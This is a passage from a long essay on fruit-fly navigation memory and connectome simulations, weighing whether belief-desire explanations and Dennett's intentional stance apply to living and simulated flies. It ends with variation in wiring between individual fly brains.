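A memory that changes so easily is useful only where the odour is predictable. In a virtual copy of a real plume, 10 of 12 flies got close to the source, but the remembered direction was a good predictor of their next entry into the plume only near the source, where the plume forms a steady ribbon. Further downwind, odour arrives from erratic directions, and Siliciano and colleagues think that flies there probably rely on reflexes or on other kinds of short-term memory. So the reflex account is probably right about some stretches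 of the journey.

### Looking for the direction in FC2 neurons

The flies' paths show that they store a direction, but not where in the brain they store it. The connectome of the central complex suggested the FC2 neurons, which connect directly to the PFL3 cells that steer the fly. FC2 neurons also receive input from several types of neuron that run across the fan-shaped body, a class that includes cells that respond to odour. If FC2 neurons set the goal during odour tracking as they do in menotaxis, their activity should point towards the corridor while a fly outside it still faces another way.

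Siliciano and colleagues recorded FC2 neurons and the EPG compass together in six flies. They used an odour corridor ten millimetres wide. Once a fly had entered it 20 times, they periodically moved it three millimetres away during a return so that the fly couldn't run into it by chance. The two signals mostly agreed before the flies met any odour, but diverged during excursions outside the corridor. FC2 activity followed the fly's heading as it left the odour, then began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. A signal that only tracked heading would have changed during the turn or after it.

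When light silenced their EPG neurons, twelve flies tended to wander off upwind, and they returned to a jumping corridor less often and less directly. The same light had no such effect on six control flies. Silencing FC2 neurons, which Mussells Pires and colleagues had not tried, also impaired tracking. This impairment is weaker evidence for memory than the recordings, because a fly without FC2 activity might have stored the way back but been unable to steer by it.

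The wiring alone could not have settled the matter, but it let researchers turn a broad claim about memory into a prediction about particular cells at a particular moment, which recordings from six flies then bore out. The memory may be stored in the strengths of synapses, as the bearings in menotaxis may be, but the researchers have not tested this. They also found no sign that FC2 neurons store a direction for *leaving* the odour, so a fly inside the corridor may just surge upwind, as the reflex account says.

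### A direction without a place or a meal

Siliciano and colleagues conclude that flies store only the direction to the edge of the odour corridor, which makes sense for an odour that shifts with the wind. Flies that lose a drop of sugar search around the spot where it was, but flies that lost the corridor did not linger where they had last met it. If they had stored a distance as well as a direction, they should also have started searching once they had gone far enough.

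There is no sign that the memory is about food either. Flies followed the 90-degree corridor even when the vinegar grew weaker as they advanced, which would be a poor way to find food. When the researchers replaced the odour with a red light that activated the flies' smell neurons directly, the flies tracked the edge of the lit corridor similarly. Siliciano and colleagues describe odours as signposts on the way to a source, and that is plausibly why edge tracking evolved. But a fly can follow an odour to its source without representing what is there. It is fair to say that the fly remembered which way the odour was, but saying that it believed there was food there goes well beyond the evidence.

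### Two tests for acting on a belief and a desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that an action deserves a belief-desire explanation only if experiments show that it depends on a belief that the action produces some outcome and a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives the corresponding tests. The animal should change what it does if the action stops producing the outcome, and also if the outcome loses its value.

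Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that failed the belief test. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. Food then came only on trials when the pigeon did not peck. The pecking died away because the signal no longer preceded food. But once the pigeon stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking prevented the food from coming, getting food when it held back should have encouraged it to keep holding back.

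*Investigating habits* describes Adams's classic test of desire. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and later gave the animals the lever again without the reward. Those that had not practised too much pressed less. Because no reward came during this last stage, they could not have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the reward.

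### How far flies have met the criteria

The training and replay experiments come close to a test of belief. When odour depended on a new heading, flies adopted that heading, and when odour no longer depended on heading, their bias faded. But the simple update rule produces the same pattern without representing what causes what. It stores the fly's heading when odour arrives, and a long walk in that direction without meeting odour doesn't change the stored heading. This may be why flies kept going after the corridor vanished. Their persistence is strong evidence of a memory, but an animal that tracked whether its action was working should eventually have tried something else, and the flies might have done so given longer.

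The test that the pigeon failed might be too easy for a fly. Suppose odour came only when the fly walked away from the place where it had last smelled it. The rule would store the new heading at the next encounter, so the fly would walk the right way without representing why that worked. A harder test would alternate training on two headings, one that brought odour on every attempt and one that brought it on only one attempt in five, until each had brought odour the same number of times. A rule unaffected by failures would weight the two headings equally, but a fly that noticed its failures should come to prefer the reliable one.

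Flies seem sensitive to missing rewards in other tasks. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* reports that a learning rule based on expected reward generally described flies' choices better than a rule without expectations, though the simpler rule fitted some flies better. *Repeated Failure in Reward Pursuit Alters Innate Drosophila Larval Behaviors* (Fei, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) links repeated failure to get a reward to changes in larvae's innate behaviour. Neither finding shows that an insect represents its own action as the cause of the reward.

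As for desire, Siliciano and colleagues tested only starved flies, so their work doesn't show whether a fly that had just eaten would return. *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* reports that in other experiments, letting flies eat their fill after they have learned to associate an odour with sugar suppresses their performance when tested. A desire for food would explain this, but so would a general loss of interest. The larvae that Schleyer and colleagues studied are better evidence of something specific, since only the reward they remembered stopped their search completely, and a different one left 68 per cent of it intact.

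In both experiments, though, the insects learned what an odour predicts, not what their own actions achieve. Testing the desire criterion requires training an animal to perform an action for an outcome and then changing how much it wants that outcome. Published tests of this kind on flies are hard to find.

### A choice between sugar and water

An experiment on mice suggests a way to run such a test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever to earn one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. They drank similar amounts of both, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

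For a fly, the two outcomes could be sugar and water. A hungry and thirsty fly on the ball would get sugar for walking with the wind on its left and water for walking with the wind on its right. The experimenter would then satisfy either its hunger or its thirst and see which heading it chose when neither reward was available. If the fly had a belief about which reward each heading brought, it should choose the heading that had brought what it still lacked. If it had stored only that both headings were good, it should show no preference.

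Cell-specific tools could make this test more precise. Activating the ISNs, which push flies towards sugar and away from water, would change what the fly is inclined to consume without filling its gut. Recording from FC2 neurons would then show whether the goal signal moved to the sugar heading before the fly turned. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* describes separate dopamine neurons for sugar and water rewards, so experimenters could also implant or block one of the two memories.

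Experimenters would have to choose the dopamine neurons carefully. *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* reports that feeding suppressed memories implanted through some of these neurons, while a memory implanted through others lasted through a week of unlimited food. A fly trained by activating the second kind would probably fail a test of desire even if flies trained with real sugar passed it. Activating dopamine neurons during the test might also interfere. *A connectome of a learning and memory center in the adult Drosophila* reports that this suppressed the learned behaviour, possibly because flies compare the reward they expect with the reward they already have.

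### Whether recordings can refute a belief

Heyes and Dickinson would not count the FC2 signal as a belief. They argue that the "cognitive map" some researchers attribute to bees has content for the bee only if it controls behaviour that is rational in the light of that content. Well-adapted behaviour isn't enough to show this, because natural selection can produce unthinking responses that look sensible in the conditions they evolved for. To distinguish rational behaviour from such responses, experimenters have to put the animal in situations where the usual connections between action and outcome no longer hold. A virtual corridor is well suited to creating those situations, but a recording made in one doesn't distinguish the two by itself. The recording confirmed that the fly has a signal for the way back and uses it. A belief-desire explanation of the return requires something like that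 signal, but it also requires that the fly go there for the sake of an outcome.

Neural data are more useful when an animal fails a behavioural test. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to the 1990 criteria partly because nobody can test a claim about a single belief in isolation. If the animal doesn't do what the claim predicts, defenders of the claim can blame some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give the example of rats that had learned to perform an action for sucrose solution. Making such rats thirsty instead of hungry changed how they acted only if they had previously been allowed to drink the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who had not allowed this would have wrongly concluded that the action didn't depend on a desire.

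Experimenters mostly have to guess whether a manipulation changed a rat's desire, but it is becoming possible to check this in a fly. Recordings from the ISNs could show whether the fly's state of need had changed, and recordings from FC2 neurons could show which heading it was about to pursue. If the ISNs had switched from favouring water to favouring sugar, the fly had tasted both rewards in its new state, and the FC2 signal still indicated the water heading, a defender of the belief-desire explanation would have few ways to reconcile the result with that explanation. They could say that the real desire lies in cells nobody has recorded, but that is a further claim about the brain, which experimenters could also test.

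Knowing the mechanism makes intentional hypotheses easier to test, though mainly because failed predictions become harder to explain away. The behavioural tests still define what counts as success. If the FC2 signal moved to the sugar heading, it would support a belief-desire explanation only because the experimenter had already trained the fly to get sugar in that direction and then changed its need.

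Even then, not everyone would count the recordings as evidence against a belief. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that attributing beliefs to animals is justified only by how well it explains their behaviour, and that a single episode can't be interpreted without a whole class of situations to compare it with. The tilted, jumping and vanishing corridors form such a class. If a belief explained what flies did across a much wider range of corridors, someone with Bennett's view could still attribute it to them, whatever the FC2 neurons were doing. Heyes and Dickinson also want to know whether a belief and a desire actually produced the action, and the recordings are evidence about that.

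## A simulated fly that finds odours and the intentional stance

Bennett would let people attribute a belief to an animal whenever this explains its behaviour well enough, whatever its neurons are doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a better-known version of this idea. He holds that if people can reliably predict something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, then it has them, and there is no deeper fact to discover. His view is hard to assess in a living fly because so much of the mechanism is still unknown. Whoever runs a simulated fly can read every number in the program, so none of its mechanism is hidden. If knowing the whole mechanism makes belief-desire explanation redundant, it should be redundant for the simulated fly.

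### A connectome that controls a body

In the October 2026 preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned the BANC map of a female fly into a network of 172,433 spiking neurons with 11.75 million connections. They used the equations and constants from Shiu and colleagues' feeding model without retuning anything. The network is untrained in the sense that nobody adjusted it to be good at finding odours.

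The network controls NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 50 milliseconds. The odour on each side of the head determines how fast the smell neurons on that side fire. Darkness in the upper part of each eye's view excites neurons that detect approaching objects, so they respond when the fly gets close to a wall. The motor neurons of each leg set the size of that leg's steps. The stepping rhythm comes from a controller in the body model, not from the connectome.

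Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources and up to four walls. They reached 30.25 sources on average, or 95 per cent. Minnick and colleagues then rewired the network, shuffling the connections between neurons but keeping each neuron's sign and number of connections. The rewired flies reached 5.80 sources, or 18 per cent. Flies without a mushroom body, the learning centre, reached 3.45, and a random walk at the same speed reached 2.20.

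The researchers also recorded the leg commands from each run and replayed them in a body whose senses were disconnected and whose starting direction was rotated by 30 degrees. This body reached 2 per cent of the sources. Flies with working senses reached 94 per cent from the same rotated start, so they were not just performing a fixed sequence of steps that happened to suit the arena.

In a smaller arena with three sources behind a wall, intact flies reached all three. Flies with 5, 10 or 20 per cent of their neurons deleted at random still reached an average of 2.53, 2.20 and 2.50 sources, respectively. The average fell to 1.30 with 30 per cent deleted and 0.30 with half deleted. Flies that lost the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses reached none, but they could also barely move their legs.

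Training can also turn the simulated flies' approach into avoidance. When a living fly smells something and is then punished, dopamine weakens some of the synapses between the Kenyon cells and the output neurons of the mushroom body. Minnick and colleagues imposed a similar weakening while the simulated flies tracked an odour, using their own signal instead of the network's dopamine neurons. All 20 flies reached the source before training and none did afterwards. The trained flies turned away, typically coming no closer than about 20 millimetres.

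### Where the untrained network goes wrong

Before giving the network a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose effects are known from living flies. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose most of that effect in the rewired network, and meet a criterion the researchers had written down in advance. Seven passed, including one in which bitter taste suppressed the response to sugar. The researchers had expected that test to fail because the most direct route from the bitter neurons to MN9 is mostly excitatory.

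Two of the passes are weaker than they sound. One test activated the steering neuron DNa02, and the other activated the PFL3 cells, which compare the fly's heading with its goal. To pass, each had to produce more activity in the legs on the activated side, and each did. But in the simulated body this makes those legs take larger steps, which turns the fly away from that side, whereas living flies turn towards it.

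The table gives some of the other mismatches.

| Stimulus | Living fly | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape | excites the motor neuron for take-off, partly through an electrical synapse | no response until the researchers add a connection to stand for the electrical synapse |
| DNp09, a descending neuron | walks forward, runs or freezes | almost no leg activity |
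| MDN, a descending neuron | walks backward | some leg activity, but the body model can only step forward |
| water taste alone | a thirsty fly extends its proboscis | MN9 stays silent |
| an odour | 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond | 68% of Kenyon cells respond |

Many of these failures come from things a wiring diagram omits. The steering neurons, for example, seem to work by reducing activity in the legs on one side, but they can't do this in a network where those legs are already silent. When the researchers made every neuron fire occasionally at random, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, though the effect fell just short of their threshold. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input, but that figure may apply only to this model.

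The excess of active Kenyon cells has a different cause. Some neurons in the first smell centre excite one another so strongly in the model that their activity sustains itself. The software that predicts transmitters also misclassified two cells that normally quieten the Kenyon cells, so in the model these two cells excite the Kenyon cells instead. Correcting this error lowers the share of active Kenyon cells only to 42 per cent.

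The simulation is therefore an unreliable guide to living flies, but a test of Dennett's view requires only a complete account of the simulated fly, which the simulation provides.

### Dennett's reply to the super-physicist

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

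An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that people need it only because they don't know enough physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from the motions of particles. A Martian and a human watch a woman answer the telephone. She tells her husband to pick up some wine, since he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the human managed without one.

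Dennett thinks the Martians would miss something objective. Somebody who wants to buy shares can telephone a broker, type an order or send a note, with the same effect on the market. A Martian could calculate the result of each set of movements separately, but would overlook what they have in common unless it saw that they are all ways of placing the same order.

*Real Patterns* (1991) explains what makes such a regularity objective. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description can contain errors, which one can either correct, making it longer, or tolerate to keep it short.

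### How much the short description saves

The program that simulates the fly updates each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, so a 20-second run requires about 34 billion updates. Somebody taking the intentional stance can instead reason that the fly wants to reach the odour and can tell which side the odour is on, so it will get there.

Twenty flies and 32 sources give 640 outcomes, each a hit or a miss, so listing them takes 640 bits. For the intact flies, the sentence "it reaches every source" is right 605 times. Specifying the 35 exceptions takes about 192 bits, so the corrected description is roughly a third as long as the list. For the rewired flies, the best such sentence is "it misses every source", which has 116 exceptions that take about 432 bits to specify. By Dennett's standard, the intact flies' behaviour contains a much stronger pattern.

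The short description doesn't specify a fly's path or speed, or which odour sources it will miss. But the description still holds after changes that would force a physicist to redo the calculation, such as rotating the fly's starting position or removing a tenth of its neurons.

So far, though, nothing in the description requires the fly to want anything. "It reaches odours" summarises where the fly goes, but a belief-desire explanation should also predict how the fly's behaviour changes when its information changes. The training experiment provides a test. If the fly approaches an odour unless it has learned that the odour is bad, it should avoid the odour after being punished while smelling it, but not after being punished without it.

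| Training | Prediction | Network as mapped: flies reaching the source | Adjusted network: flies reaching the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | approach | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| odour and reinforcement together | avoid | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| reinforcement without odour | approach | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the network as mapped, the explanation is right for only 40 of the 60 flies. The Kenyon cells in this network keep firing when there is no odour, so the reinforcement weakens the same synapses whether or not there is an odour. Minnick and colleagues adjusted the network by reducing one class of synapse in the smell system to 15 per cent of its mapped strength, which brought the activity of the Kenyon cells close to that of living flies. With the adjusted network, the explanation is right for all 60.

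Knowledge of the mechanism therefore improved the prediction exactly where the simulated fly learned something irrational. Dennett expects this, because the intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, and he recommends returning to the design stance when it isn't. But nobody could have told from the approach behaviour alone how differently the two networks would learn, so the intentional stance's success in one set of situations is a weak reason to trust it in another.

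### What the hand-written rule contributes

A more serious problem is that the researchers wrote the rule that turns the fly towards the odour. The program compares the odour on the two sides of the head directly, without consulting any neuron. It then shortens the steps of the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, which turns the fly to that side. The size of those steps, as a fraction of normal, is

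1 − 0.8 *e v*

but never less than 0.3. Here *e* depends on the difference in odour and is practically 1 once the two sides differ by half a per cent. The network supplies *v*, which is the number of spikes from output neurons that promote approach, minus the number from those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. If *v* is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side instead, and the fly turns away.

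The table shows what this means in the arena with three sources when *e* is 1.

| Simulated fly | *v* | Step size on the side with more odour | Average sources reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 1.41 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| mushroom body removed, *v* fixed by hand | 0.70 | 0.44 | 3.00 |
| rewired | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| intact, *v* fixed by hand | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Any value of *v* above 0.875 produces the same steps as the intact fly's 1.41, because the steps are already at their minimum. The intact fly's value also seems to vary very little, since its output neurons' average activity stayed between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per 50 milliseconds in all 180 runs. A constant can therefore replace the mushroom body in this task. With *v* fixed at 1.44, even the rewired flies reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources.

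The researchers' choices also affect the value of *v*. They set the constant so that an untrained, intact fly would score about 1.44. Based on experiments on living flies, they classed 75 output neurons as promoting approach and 25 as promoting avoidance. Before training, the approach group fired 103 spikes per 50 milliseconds and the avoidance group 50, or 1.4 spikes per approach neuron and 2.0 per avoidance neuron. The balance is positive only because there are three times as many approach neurons.

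In another version, Minnick and colleagues added up the spikes of all the output neurons. The intact flies still found nearly all the sources, but training no longer made them avoid the odour, because a sum of spikes can't be negative. The learned avoidance therefore depends on how the researchers chose to read the network's output as well as on the weakened synapses.

The wiring contributes by carrying activity from the smell neurons to the output neurons, which the rewired network largely fails to do, and by keeping the legs moving. The replay experiment also shows that the flies need their senses, regardless of who wrote the rule. But the comparison between 95 and 18 per cent mostly shows that one network's output is a large enough positive number and the other's isn't. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

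The rule closely resembles one of Loeb's tropisms, with odour in place of light. "It turns towards the side with more odour" is as short as "it wants to reach the odour" and predicts the fly's approach about as well.

The two descriptions make different predictions when the odour disappears. The living flies that Siliciano and colleagues studied remembered the way back to an odour they could no longer smell, so Loeb's kind of description makes the wrong prediction for them. In the simulated fly, *e* falls to zero when there is no difference in odour, so the rule doesn't make it turn. "It knows where the odour is and wants to get there" would wrongly predict that the simulated fly goes back. The simulated fly also never needs a memory in these arenas, because they have no wind and the odour gets steadily stronger towards each source.

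### Usefulness, truth and thermostats

Many philosophers object that a useful description may still be false, as when sailors navigate by assuming that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the earth. Fodor, for example, thought that belief-desire explanations are true only if an animal has inner states that carry the right content and cause its behaviour. On this view, successful prediction would be evidence for such states but would not be enough to make the explanations true.

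Dennett replies that beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are. Statements about a chair's centre of gravity are true and help to predict when the chair will tip over, even though the centre of gravity isn't a part that anybody could remove. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but doesn't help anybody predict anything. Somebody who sees the pattern in people's behaviour can bet on it and win, which would be a strange coincidence if the pattern were only in the observer's mind.

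He also reverses Fodor's order of enquiry, in which we first find representations inside something and then decide that it has beliefs. On his view, we first find that the intentional stance works, and then try to interpret some of the thing's inner states as representations. In the simulated fly, the nearest thing to a desire is *v*. The nearest thing to a belief about where the odour is, *e*, is unexpectedly a line of code outside the brain. The belief-desire description may fit the whole program, but it is a mistake to apply it to the connectome. We can't detect this mistake from the intentional stance, because the stance applies to whole systems. The researchers revealed it through experiments in which they replaced the mushroom body with a constant.

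Another common objection is that the stance fits too many things, even a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. Dennett accepts that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, but he doesn't think that every attribution of beliefs and desires is justified. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there predicts nothing that we didn't know about lecterns. A thermostat is a slightly better case, but its states are hardly about temperature in particular, since the same device could control the water in a tank if somebody connected it to a float and a valve. As a system gets more senses and ways of acting, fewer such substitutions are possible without rebuilding it, and the content of its states becomes more definite.

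On this scale, the simulated fly's approach is close to the thermostat. If the program compared brightness instead of odour, the same rule would steer the fly towards light, with no change to the mushroom body. Dennett's answer to the objection is reasonable, but it means that finding a real pattern isn't enough to justify talk of beliefs and desires. The intentional description also has to predict something that a simpler description of similar length gets wrong. It doesn't do this for the simulated fly's approach, and it does better in the training experiment only in the adjusted network.

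### A fly that looks for banana

People often apply the intentional stance on much less evidence. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly and announced that it had uploaded a fly's brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says the fly seems to be looking for pieces of banana to eat, with occasional pauses to groom itself. Futurism quoted a claim that the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics drove these behaviours.

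The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and invisible taste cues guide the fly to the food. A few of the model's neurons control the body. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement. Controllers trained to imitate the walking of real flies turn the neurons' signals into leg movements. The model also has a visual system, but its activity is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

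Hand-chosen settings are common in this field. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) note that modellers often leave the strength of a body's actuators as a free parameter because it is difficult to measure. The error is in what viewers infer from the fly's behaviour. The model largely lacks internal states, so the fly has no hunger that a meal could satisfy, even though its search for food suggests hunger. It interrupts that search because virtual dust has activated the touch neurons of its antennae, though it seems to have decided to clean itself.

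One video is also poor evidence of a real pattern. To test whether "it wants the banana" predicts anything, one would have to move the food, block the route and rewire the brain, as Minnick and colleagues did with their fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders couldn't run these tests at the time. The company warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

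Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded by connecting a simulated fly to a network based on a worm's connectome. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team used deep learning to make the network move the fly, which walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't explain the walk. The explanation must lie mainly in the trained decoder between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs.

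### Flies that play video games

After the male fly's connectome was released in September 2026, programmers connected it to video games. In Alex Wormuth's version of *Doom*, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes this as rewarding survival and punishing mistakes, and says that such projects show a mapped brain producing "functional decisions". Jessica Paquette used the same map to play *Super Mario 64*. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that in her video Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

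The intentional stance gives a good reason not to say that these flies want to win. Somebody who assumes that Mario wants to get past a wall will predict that he tries another route, and will usually be wrong. Stimulating a fly's dopamine neurons is a punishment only if the fly then does less of whatever it was doing beforehand. In both cases the programmer decided which neural activity presses which button, so the activity counts as a "decision" to shoot only because of how the programmer assigned the buttons.

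Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that a version that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, can't play tracks other than the one it was trained on, though it looks more skilful. Its developer trained it too closely on that track, and it makes little use of what it sees. Assuming that it is trying to hit the blocks therefore correctly predicts success on the trained track but wrongly predicts success on others. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. He writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in some that train a very flexible program on top of the connectome and in others that adjust the connectome's own connections.

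He reasons that if a network's activity varies richly enough with its input, a trained layer can convert that activity into the right button presses, and a network with random wiring might work just as well. To credit the connectome with the performance, a programmer would have to train the same layers on a rewired network and show that it plays worse.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made this comparison for walking. They built a network from the wiring of the FlyWire brain and trained its input and output layers, along with several properties of each neuron. The network first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already control walking, then improved by trial and error. On the sharpest turns they compared, its average heading error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for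 a network with rewired connections, 13.9 for an ordinary network with more parameters, and 125 for a random graph.

This is better evidence than the game demonstrations, since all four networks were trained the same way. The rewired network lacked the real network's synapse counts, but Jin and colleagues report that the real wiring did best even without them. The biological wiring seems to make walking easier to learn, but it is much less clear that the trained network walks the way a fly does. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues found that their feeding model lost its response to bitter taste if glutamate excited neurons. Training may compensate for such errors, so good performance doesn't rule them out.

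Jin and colleagues also suggest that the activity shows how "motor intentions" pass through the network. But the simulated fly doesn't choose where to walk. Of the 1,253 numbers it receives at each step, 455 describe the path it should follow and the direction it should face. Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards it will predict its route well, because the researchers supply the route.

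## Individual brains that differ and behaviour that stays the same

The simulated flies in Minnick and colleagues' odour experiments all had the same brain, copied from one female, whereas real flies' brains differ. If flies with different wiring can want the same thing, explaining their behaviour by what they want may work for all of them, while explaining it by one fly's neurons works only for that fly. Philosophers have long used a version of this argument to argue that neuroscience could not replace psychology. We now have several connectomes of one species, so we can check how much the brains differ.

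### How much of the wiring recurs

In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared three half-brains: the two sides of the FlyWire female's brain and the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. They estimate that 99 per cent of the hemibrain's neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire.

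The hemibrain's cell types were harder to find again in FlyWire. The hemibrain team had sorted its neurons into 5,235 types by shape. Schlegel and colleagues found 56 per cent unambiguously and another 13 per cent after merging or splitting some, but could not identify the remaining third. They think most of the missing types reflect quirks of one individual, which nobody could have recognised from a single half-brain. They now accept a group of neurons as a type only if its members resemble neurons in another brain more than they resemble any other neurons in their own.

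Later maps have been easier to match. *Distributed control circuits* links 147,846 BANC neurons to known types, and Berg and colleagues had to revise the types of only about 4 per cent of FlyWire neurons when matching them to the male map.

Schlegel and colleagues also compared connections, counting all the synapses from one cell type to another as one connection.

| Comparison | Two sides of one female | Two females |
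|---|---|---|
| connections found again | 59 to 61% | 53% |
| average size of the counterpart of a 30-synapse connection | 31 synapses | 29 synapses |
| smallest quarter of those counterparts | 21 synapses or fewer | fewer than 13 |
| smallest 5% of those counterparts | 1 to 8 synapses | 1 or 2 |
| cell types with a different number of cells | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 |

Strong connections recur much more reliably than weak ones. A connection with one synapse in the hemibrain has only a 16 per cent chance of being found on both sides of FlyWire. Connections of more than ten synapses recur over 90 per cent of the time. They are 16 per cent of all connections but contain about 79 per cent of the synapses. More than half of the connections in a fly's wiring diagram may therefore be unique to that fly, but most of its synapses belong to connections that other flies share.

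Some of the variation is not biological. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the errors that tracing and synapse detection introduce and found that these could account for about 65 per cent of the variation in connection strength between the two sides of FlyWire. They advise against interpreting differences in strength of 30 per cent or less. But some differences are too large to be errors. For example, one descending neuron receives 34 synapses from a certain cell type on the right side of FlyWire and none on the left or in the hemibrain.

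The clearest difference between the two females is in the mushroom body. FlyWire has about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side and the hemibrain has 1,917. One subtype is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire, perhaps because of diet, since a shortage of protein can make larvae produce more of these cells. But each cell of this subtype samples fewer kinds of odour signal in FlyWire (5.7 on one side and 5.9 on the other) than in the hemibrain (8.8), and receives proportionally less inhibition. As a group, these cells therefore provide a similar share of the input to the mushroom body's output neurons in both females. Schlegel and colleagues calculated how many odour signals each cell should sample to make odours as easy as possible to tell apart. The best number was lower for the fly with more cells, which is consistent with the wiring.

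### Differences between males and females

Most cell types are the same in both sexes. Berg and colleagues' published abstract reports 8,069 shared types, 138 that differ between the sexes, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females, so about 94 per cent are shared. The proportion of neurons with different connections is less certain. The preprint gives 18 per cent of neurons in the male central brain and 8 per cent in the female, while the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives 12 and 4 per cent, possibly because the counting methods differ.

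The preprint shows how easily errors can look like sex differences. A statistical test flagged 11 per cent of the connections between shared cell types as different in the two sexes. The researchers reviewed the 500 types that appeared most often in these results and reclassified fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from tracing problems or inconsistent definitions of types, so they excluded all the flagged connections between shared types. In another case, a visual neuron present on both sides of the female brain was missing from the first optic lobe mapped in the male. Its absence could have passed for a sex difference until the researchers found the neuron in the male's other optic lobe.

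Other differences are probably real and affect behaviour. Both sexes have vpoEN neurons, which respond to the male's courtship song. In females, they excite neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating. Males lack those neurons, and their vpoEN neurons instead contact P1 neurons, whose activity leads males to court and fight. The vpoEN neurons look the same in both sexes, but 48 per cent of their output connections differ.

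All these comparisons involve very few animals. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that researchers will probably need dozens more connectomes to measure natural variation properly.

### Wiring differences that affect behaviour

Experiments on living flies can link wiring to behaviour without a connectome for each animal. In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (2020), Gerit Linneweber and colleagues let flies walk between two black stripes that the flies could see but not reach. Some flies walked almost straight back and forth, while others wandered more widely.

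The researchers traced this difference to the dorsal cluster neurons, visual neurons that send fibres to the opposite side of the brain. Chance variation during development makes the wiring of these neurons more lopsided in some flies than in others. The more lopsided a fly's wiring was, the straighter it walked towards the stripes. Silencing the neurons removed this correlation, and making the wiring more lopsided made flies walk straighter. This is good evidence that the wiring causes the difference in behaviour.

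Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, found that even flies with the same genes and upbringing differed in which of two unpleasant odours they preferred. These preferences correlated with the activity of neurons in the first smell centre and with the amount of a synaptic protein in the cells that send them input. A simulation with random variation in these synapses reproduced the pattern of differences between flies' neural responses. Because the link to behaviour is a correlation, it is weaker evidence of a cause than Linneweber and colleagues' manipulation of the wiring.

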